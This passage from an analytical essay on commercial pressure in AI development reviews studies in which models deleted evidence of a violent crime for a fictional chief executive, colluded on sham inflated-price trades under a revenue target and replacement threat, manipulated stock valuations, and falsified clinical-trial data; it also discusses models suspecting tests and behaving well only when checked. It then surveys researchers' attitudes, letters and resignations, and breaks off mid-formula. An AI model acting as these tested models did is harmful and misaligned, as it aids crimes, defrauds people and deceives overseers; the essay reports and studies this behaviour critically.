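A further 3,240 trials on four models tested other objectives, without the warnings about raising too much or too little. A profit goal alone increased acceptance of the reassurance by 8.3 points. Telling the model to maximise efficiency or growth increased it by 9.7 points, and asking for sound business judgment increased it by 7.2. An instruction to prioritise safety had almost no effect. According to So, the direction of the goal matters. That seems right, but the results also suggest that the effect is not specific to profit. A public hospital that told its assistant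 to maximise efficiency might have the same problem.

### Asking models to hide a crime

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested a much more blatant case. The model monitors staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, and its primary goal is to keep the firm profitable. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to see the chief executive in the basement and then writes to a colleague that he is trapped there and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that he has dealt with the man "permanently" and asks it to delete the man's messages.

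Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those they reasoned openly about the fraud or violence first. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large, complied every time. Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking complied in half of their runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

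The experiment cannot separate the effect of the profit goal from that of plain obedience, because the instructions also told the model to obey the chief executive and to delete messages that could expose the firm to liability, and Rivasseau ran no version without the profit goal. The refusals are also hard to interpret, because the models may have suspected a test. When he asked the four well-behaved models whether they were in one, Claude Sonnet 4 always said yes and GPT-5.2 usually did, though the question itself may have given them the idea. In earlier trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had sometimes complied when the evidence of violence was subtler.

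*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a setting closer to running a business than a short, dramatic text is. The models ran competing coffee companies for weeks of simulated time. When told only to maximise net income over 90 days, the models evaluated did nothing improper. The researchers then gave two rival coffee roasters a 30-day revenue target and threatened to replace them if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that they sell each other the same amount of coffee at about 60 times the market price, so that both could book the revenue. When another copy of Astra ran the rival, the two made such a trade in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same target and refused every time.

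Adding one sentence, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices. Changing the accounting rules worked less well. When Sugiura and colleagues set a profit target and wrote down overpriced stock at the end of the run, these trades became rare, but the two copies of Astra started manipulating the market price used to value the stock.

### What a misaligned superintelligence would add

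In the cover-up scenario, the dangerous goal belongs to the chief executive. The models that helped him did what their employer wanted, so they failed at value alignment rather than goal alignment. A superintelligence that obeyed a criminal would be extremely dangerous, but the criminal could still tell it to stop, whereas a misaligned one pursuing its own goals might refuse.

Commercial training could lead to misaligned superintelligence if rewards for sales or approval gave a model a general goal, such as winning people over by any means, rather than a habit of writing in a certain style. The goal would have to survive later safety training, perhaps because the model behaved well whenever it expected people to check. The model would also have to be capable enough to keep pursuing the goal when people tried to stop it.

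None of these experiments tests that sequence. El and Zou looked for deception only in the task they had trained the models on, so the models may have learned only to write like advertisers. They cite Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples also behaved harmfully or deceptively in other tasks. This makes a wider effect plausible, but those examples were themselves unsafe, whereas El and Zou rewarded only popularity. A better test would train a model to sell headphones and then check whether it lies about its programming work or tries to avoid retraining.

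GPT-4o comes closest to misalignment in the strict sense, because its training produced flattery that OpenAI's guidelines discouraged. But neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the model tried to prevent its withdrawal.

### Whether developers can avoid the problem

Some models resisted the temptation to break rules in every test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 workplace tasks with performance targets that tempted them to break rules. In one task, a model had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but found only 30 eligible, so it falsified the laboratory results of 25 others. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 62.8% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in none of 80. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also has investors and rivals, so commercial pressure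 on a developer does not make this behaviour inevitable.

However, a model that resists in one test may fail in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely reacted to So's profit goal but deleted the evidence in all ten of Rivasseau's runs. Newer models are not reliably better. Li and colleagues found that the rate of violations fell in five of nine model families but rose in the other four. It rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5, for example. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave in situations that nobody had tested.

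A business that wants to prevent bad behaviour caused by instructions can do so easily, as the added sentence in the coffee simulation shows. Fixing behaviour that comes from training can drive away the developer's customers. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a plan to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to the report that Low reproduces.

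OpenAI said it balances users' feedback with expert review. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it also said it does not measure success by time spent, though it does track whether people return. It eventually scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, and some users protested again. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI had much less to lose.

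## What AI researchers say they would refuse to do

If commercial pressure pushes companies towards unsafe work, premises 4 and 5 imply that researchers are the people who could stop it, if enough of them refused to do it. Social scientists have asked AI researchers what work they would refuse, but their questions were mainly about military projects. Others have asked the separate question of how dangerous researchers think AI is, which is relevant because someone who sees no danger has little reason to refuse.

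### Refusing military work

The most direct answers come from a survey conducted in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

Each respondent gave an opinion on two of three kinds of work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies of the country where they did research: surveillance tools, logistics algorithms for storing and moving military supplies, and lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose targets and fire on their own once a person has activated them. Strong opposition to other researchers doing this work was 58% for the weapons, 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics algorithms.

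Respondents who opposed a kind of work then chose which actions they would take if their own organisation decided to do it. Of those who opposed the weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves, 42% would "resign or threaten to resign", and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Among all respondents, 31% would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out publicly in the media or online.

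Company staff gave milder answers about a broader range of military work. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of people with AI skills at American AI companies, conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, a rate of 4%. A later CSET summary, *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, gives 164 responses and a rate of 1.4%.

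In a CSET survey, 38% of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the US Department of Defense, nearly 40% felt neutral, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative.

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they described one of five imaginary defence contracts, chosen at random, and asked respondents to suppose that their employer was considering a bid. 86% were willing to work on predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, compared with 42% for headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. These percentages are rough, because each version went to only 19 to 27 people. Respondents who disliked the battlefield projects mostly said they would avoid working on them. Resigning or threatening to resign, joining a public protest, and speaking out publicly were among the least popular choices.

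Zhang and colleagues found broadly similar attitudes to military work among their academic and industry respondents. The difference in whether academics and company staff talk about resigning therefore probably has more to do with the projects, since a headset that helps a soldier is easier to accept than a machine that decides whom to shoot. A survey by the think tank RAND supports this. It collected responses from 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, with a response rate of 1.1%. CSET reports that most were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. However, RAND asked only about comfort, and an engineer can be uncomfortable with a project and still work on it.

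### How dangerous researchers think AI is

Three more recent studies asked researchers about the risks of AI, and their findings seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked researchers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger survey from University College London (UCL). *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers about automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train further AI systems.

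| Study | Date | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 15% | How likely is advanced AI to cause human extinction or something similarly bad? | Median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
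| Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former frontier company staff | 14% | How worrying is automated AI research compared with other AI risks? | 20 of 25 named it among the most severe and urgent risks |

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey and analysed answers from 4,260 of them, or about 4%. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey.

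The results of the two large surveys are compatible. The UCL question measures which worry comes first, so it doesn't show how many researchers take extinction seriously. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is certain to flood the internet with lies. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction would be 5%, but all 100 might reasonably name misinformation as their biggest worry.

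Answers to the UCL survey depended heavily on the form of the question. When respondents could tick any number of harms from a list, 77% ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. When they had to name their greatest worry in their own words, 8.8% named misinformation and only 3.2% named the pursuit of profit, about as many as named existential risk. But a majority agreed when the survey gave them the statement that the technology industry has too much influence on AI research priorities.

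The existential risk figure is also smaller because O'Donovan and colleagues put related worries in separate categories: alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and people losing control over their lives (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, though the true total may be lower because some answers fell into more than one category. Even 12% would be a small minority, but it would be larger than the share for any single worry on the list.

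The AI Impacts survey has the opposite weakness, because it raises the idea of extinction itself and asks respondents to estimate the probability. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such wording promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Wording did affect other answers. Respondents who were asked how likely AI was to outperform people at every task by certain dates gave answers that implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Those who were asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away.

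The extinction estimates were steadier. Across the several wordings Grace and colleagues used, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace also responds to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result. It doesn't resolve Dietterich's objection, since people who have never considered a question may be especially likely to be influenced by its wording.

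The 20 out of 25 figure from the interviews can't be generalised to 80% of AI researchers because of how Field and colleagues recruited participants. They found some by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and a training programme for alignment researchers. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered automated AI research. Field and colleagues do not claim to have measured the opinion of the field.

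The interviews are more useful for showing how frontier company staff differ from academics. Company researchers said they regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves, and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that people who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The UCL survey may understate concern at the companies where a refusal would matter most, because 77% of its respondents were at universities or research organisations. But company researchers told Field and colleagues that firm believers often leave academia for frontier companies, and more sceptical participants said the companies gain from exaggerating what their systems will do.

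Many researchers would also like AI to develop more slowly. In the UCL survey, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions differ too much to establish a trend. Someone can also want the whole industry to slow down but keep working at full speed until it does, as the heads of several AI companies have done.

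### From weapons to superintelligence

Zhang et al. and Aiken et al. asked what researchers would refuse to do, but only in military and intelligence work. Even if everyone answered honestly, the results would be a poor guide to what work on superintelligence researchers would refuse.

One reason is that researchers distrust armies more than they distrust AI companies. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how far they trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73 on average. Respondents as a whole gave OpenAI 1.50, the highest score for any company, and Google 1.35. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, more than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount. Researchers who refuse to build weapons can blame a distant customer, but to refuse to build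 superintelligence they have to conclude that colleagues they trust are making a terrible mistake.

Weapons work is also easier to recognise than work on superintelligence. Zhang and colleagues could define an autonomous weapon in one sentence, but a frontier company can work towards superintelligence without giving any project that label. The work consists of larger training runs, better coding agents and faster experiments, most of which also improve a product. Field and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they asked about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One participant warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a researcher could promise to resign once AI does 90% of the company's research, but what counts as research could be disputed for months. Another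 participant worried that red lines would hold back beneficial work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

Refusing to do capability work would often be harder than refusing to work on autonomous weapons. Three-quarters of the people who opposed autonomous weapons said they would avoid the project, which is feasible at a university or a large company with plenty of other work. At a company whose main business is training ever more capable models, someone who objects to capability work has fewer other projects to move to. They could join the safety team, but the company could then hire someone else to do the capability work.

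Even researchers who think the danger is enormous may decide to stay at AI companies. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that a leading Anthropic researcher gave this estimate in September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. The two seem to have agreed more about the risk than about how to respond. Someone who expects a less careful company to build superintelligence anyway may believe that staying makes everyone safer, whereas few opponents of autonomous weapons would join a weapons project to improve it.

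Researchers have a much stronger personal reason to refuse work on superintelligence than on autonomous weapons. A misaligned superintelligence might kill them and everyone they love, whereas an autonomous weapon is unlikely to kill the engineer who designs it. If the danger became obvious, many more than 31% might walk out, but it may not become obvious in time.

### How well the answers predict behaviour

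Saying that you would resign is easier than resigning. The respondents in 2019 did not have to give up a salary, explain the decision to their families or risk losing a visa. Zhang and colleagues also combined resigning and threatening to resign in one option, so the 31% includes an unknown number of people who would only threaten. A threat does not always lead to a resignation. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal never had to.

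Another problem is that most people didn't respond. Only 17% of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted replied, and 31% of those said they would resign or threaten to. If none of the others would have, the true share among everyone contacted would be about 5%. If all of them would have, it would be 88%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that the people who replied were typical. The survey by Aiken and colleagues had a much lower response rate, so almost any result would be possible.

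Zhang and colleagues used public information to compare respondents with a sample of the people who hadn't replied. They found that 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of non-respondents, and a third were studying for a PhD, compared with a fifth. Respondents had also published less influential work on average. The survey therefore underrepresents the senior company researchers whose departure would hurt an AI company most. These researchers may lose valuable shares by leaving, but those who have already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign more easily than a student can.

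Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in images, allows a rough comparison between survey answers and real behaviour. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's involvement, and Aiken and colleagues report that "several" resigned in protest. If several means a dozen, that is about 0.4% of those who signed. Survey respondents also preferred signing petitions and avoiding projects to leaving, but 31% would have been far too high an estimate of the share who resigned.

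The comparison is somewhat unfair to the respondents. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, so employees who might have resigned no longer had a reason to. Image recognition is also very different from a weapon that fires on its own. A proper test would be to ask researchers what they would do, then follow the same people when their employer made the decision they had objected to. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Aiken and colleagues did this, so the 31% is better evidence of how strongly researchers disapproved of autonomous weapons in 2019 than of how many would have left their jobs.

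## Letters and resignations by AI researchers

AI researchers have protested in public often enough since 2018 that we can compare their survey answers with what they do. Thousands have signed letters, hundreds have threatened to leave and a few dozen have left. The comparison is rough, because a researcher who quietly moves to another project leaves no public record.

### Two letters that got results

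In April 2018 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they began. They asked him to cancel the contract and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed when the letter became public, and about 4,000 eventually did. In May, before the outcome of the protest was known, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over the project.

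On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Google met only part of the second demand. The principles it published a week later ruled out weapons but allowed other military work, and in 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons.

On 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees sent the board a letter demanding that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signers warned that they might otherwise accept Microsoft's offer of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman had his job back within two days.

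The signers gave up nothing by threatening to leave. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal had put that deal in doubt. The episode is strong evidence for premise 4, because the board could not run a company that almost everyone was ready to leave. It is less encouraging for premise 5, because the staff used their power to overrule a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission before investors' returns. Many of them may sincerely have thought the directors reckless, since the directors had barely explained their decision. But signing also served their financial interests, whereas a researcher who refuses capability work usually has to give something up.

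### Resignations from safety teams

Several of OpenAI's safety researchers made personal sacrifices in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists exposed it, and he kept the shares.

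In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team working on aligning superintelligence, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and urged OpenAI to put safety first. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety had left by August.

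Most of the best-known researchers who left OpenAI objected to the company rather than to their work. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue his alignment research, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo turned to forecasting, and in June he and other current and former staff signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to let employees criticise them.

Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril". He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but did not accuse the company of any particular failure or ask it for anything. He planned to study poetry. PC Gamer reported that one observer was by then calling the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre".

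Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that advertising would tempt the company to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements. Her resignation was more directly about the profit motive than any other in this period, although it concerned a product already on sale.

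### Military letters in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon later that month prompted a new round of letters. In *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic had refused. More than 300 people at Google and 60 at OpenAI had signed by 27 February. OpenAI nevertheless made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

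In April about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Two of its researchers, Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori, resigned after the deal, and staff at Google DeepMind began a union drive.

The 2026 letter may have failed where the Maven letter succeeded partly because a smaller share of employees signed it. Google had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, and nearly 5% of them signed the Maven letter. By 2026 the workforce had more than doubled, so the 600 signatures were about 0.3% of it. Refusal had also become riskier for the company, because the government had just shown in its treatment of Anthropic what it might do to a supplier that said no.

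### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It therefore asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

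The statement itself did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it. Some went further in personal comments published alongside the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

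The list of signers grew quickly at first and then very slowly. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy on the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signatures. The statement's website later showed 1,171, and Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported over 1,300 by 9 September. Almost nine in ten of those people had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably collected most of the names privately before publication.

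Anthropic's staff supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. Google has far more employees than Anthropic, so these figures reflect each company's culture more than its size. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) signed anonymously.

Amodei and at least four of Anthropic's other co-founders signed by name. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. These signatures came close to a corporate endorsement, at least in Anthropic's case, although the comments on the site are explicitly personal.

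The request also fitted what the two leading companies had already said. In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace. Employees who signed in July were therefore asking for something their employers had publicly supported or could easily accept. Those who signed anonymously may have wanted privacy for reasons unrelated to work, but some probably feared consequences even from a statement that their own bosses had signed.

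Little changed as a direct result. Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after publication, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. Pachocki and Chen had broken no promise, because signing did not commit them to anything. The White House Accord in September introduced audits but did not limit speed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, was on the list that akrolsmir saved. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from large amounts of text. Six weeks later, on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, he announced on X that he had resigned. Nolan's first report gives the day as Monday, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, both give Tuesday, which matches the date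 on the post.

Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. Executives toned down their fears for the press and expressed them in private. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) also quotes his view that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

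Coxon's argument was mainly about incentives. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it to happen because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people at the company were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this made it easier to justify pressing on.

Coxon's proposals were brief. He wrote that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He asked researchers whether they wanted to start a training run for a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Even Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry altogether, asked his colleagues to speak up rather than stop work.

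He gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving, because employees own none until they have stayed six months, and he told Axios he had been there only four. (paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two.) Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and its share sale in November, so the shares would have become considerably more valuable. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks this sacrifice protects him from charges of hypocrisy. It mostly does, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

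Forlini mainly complains that Coxon was vague. He published no emails, named no project that regulators could shut down and identified no leader who had ignored a warning. Other journalists agreed with her, and one pointed out that he had revealed nothing new about either company. The criticism is fair if Coxon meant to expose wrongdoing, but it matters less for an argument about incentives, which anyone can check against public facts such as the companies' spending commitments. Forlini is wrong to suggest that he offered no remedy. He proposed a clear one, a temporary ban, though he said little about how it would work.

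### Replies from colleagues

Coxon had spent only a few months at Anthropic and did not work on safety, so his word alone was weak evidence of what its staff believe. His colleagues supplied better evidence. Evan Hubinger replied the same night that "Jacob is correct," put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

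Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, also replied in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He attributed companies' decision to keep building to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that they have no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that nudge the systems towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's description "broadly accurate".

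Marks's reply supports the diagnosis in premises 2 and 3 unusually well, because a current employee with a financial stake in the company named commercial pressure as one of the causes. However, this is one person's opinion, and he did not estimate how much of the problem would remain without that pressure. Neither he nor Hubinger resigned.

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Leike's had reached about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed Coxon's warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives more weight to timing, because public anger about data centres had grown since February and the audience was ready for bad news about AI. He also warns that repetition can make a claim seem plausible whether or not it is true. Coxon had also given The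 Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview, which it published minutes before his thread appeared. These factors may explain why the post spread, but they don't make Coxon more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma.

### From the resignation to December

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay calling for a slowdown. Altman agreed the same day and promised that, like Amodei, he would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Reece (2026) reproduces his reply in *Pacing the frontier*. Musk and Demis Hassabis also agreed, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. On Sunday Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

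Most of the evidence suggests that Coxon's resignation did not change the minds of the four AI company heads who spoke out within a week of it. Amodei had already signed the July statement. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that he and other OpenAI leaders had given their own warnings days before Coxon's. The resignation probably affected when the executives spoke and how many people listened more than it affected what they proposed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which rules out the temporary ban that Coxon had raised.

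Critics distrust the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Trent suspects that slowing frontier development would protect the leading companies from competitors. Altman's agreement is some evidence against this, since a company that has fallen behind would normally want only the leader to slow down. But both companies would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

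Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell", and in the UK a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, as Reason reported in November. Sanders had been working on legislation before Coxon resigned. Congress has not passed the bill.

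By early December Amodei had written a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five elements Amodei wants in any law, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. These are more concrete than anything in the July statement. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but a company can withhold a model from customers and still train its successor, and nobody has adopted a ban on improving capabilities.

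### What the researchers refused

| Case | What they asked for | How many took part | Cost to them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signed and about a dozen resigned | The dozen lost their jobs | Google let the contract expire and ruled out weapons until 2025 |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should resign and reinstate Altman | More than 700 of about 770 staff | None | Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left |
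| OpenAI safety departures, 2024 | Leike wanted OpenAI to put safety first | About 14 of roughly 30 staff working on AGI safety | Their jobs; Kokotajlo also risked $1.7 million | OpenAI dissolved one team and dropped its ban on criticism |
| Sharma and Hitzig, February 2026 | Sharma asked for nothing; Hitzig opposed advertising in ChatGPT | 2 | Their jobs | OpenAI went ahead with advertising |
| Military letters, 2026 | Employers should refuse certain military uses | More than 360 signed in February and about 600 in April; 2 resigned | The two lost their jobs | OpenAI and Google both made agreements with the Pentagon |
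| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should support tools for slowing AI | More than 1,300 | None known | No direct change |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Researchers should call for different conditions; governments might need a temporary ban | 1, with public support from colleagues | His job and his Anthropic shares | More public attention, but no ban |

In their letters, staff who objected to military work asked their employers to turn down a particular customer, while staff who feared superintelligence asked a government to develop tools and promised nothing themselves. Amodei could sign *Pacing the Frontier* because it was not addressed to him, whereas the Maven letter was addressed to Google's chief executive.

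However, calling the military letters refusals makes them sound braver than they were. The thousands of people who signed the Maven letter did not promise to quit if Google renewed the contract. They asked the company to refuse, and only the dozen who resigned refused themselves. Their letter had the advantage that Google could grant the request on its own by letting one contract lapse, whereas no single company can create an international system for pacing AI.

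In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but few worked at the companies that would have had to stop. It was easier for outsiders to demand a halt because they didn't have to carry it out, and none of the companies paused.

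Resignations do not follow the same division. Kokotajlo, Leike and Coxon all left over the dangers of advanced AI, with no military involvement. Coxon is the clearest counterexample because he left both capability work and the industry. The others worked on safety or governance, so their departures did not directly reduce the labour going into making models more capable.

None of these cases is a collective refusal of capability work. This is hard to attribute to an inability to organise, because OpenAI's staff put together a credible mass threat in three days with their letter of November 2023. They had jobs waiting for them, shares to protect and a demand that their directors could meet at once. Researchers who wanted their company to stop training a model would also have a demand that could be met at once, but probably not the waiting jobs or the shares to protect. They might also doubt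 that stopping would help, for the competitive reasons given in *Pacing the Frontier*. Or, if Wildeford is right, most researchers may not want to stop yet.

Some refusals happen before a researcher is hired. In his second essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. This would let researchers use their bargaining power to change what a company does without giving up a career. Mowshowitz worries that applicants might praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, in which case its rivals would be responding to a preference that hardly anyone holds.

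## How much a refusal slows a company

A company that loses a researcher loses that person's labour and perhaps some knowledge that few others have. It may have to pay a replacement more. It also loses someone who might have objected to a more dangerous project later. A refusal can therefore make a company both slower and less careful.

### A formula for the lost pace

Suppose a share q of a company's researchers refuse to do capability work, and the company replaces a share r of them. It keeps a fraction 1 − q(1 − r) of its research labour. The pace of research falls by less than the labour does, because chips and AI agents also contribute. If a stands for how heavily research depends on people, the lost pace is

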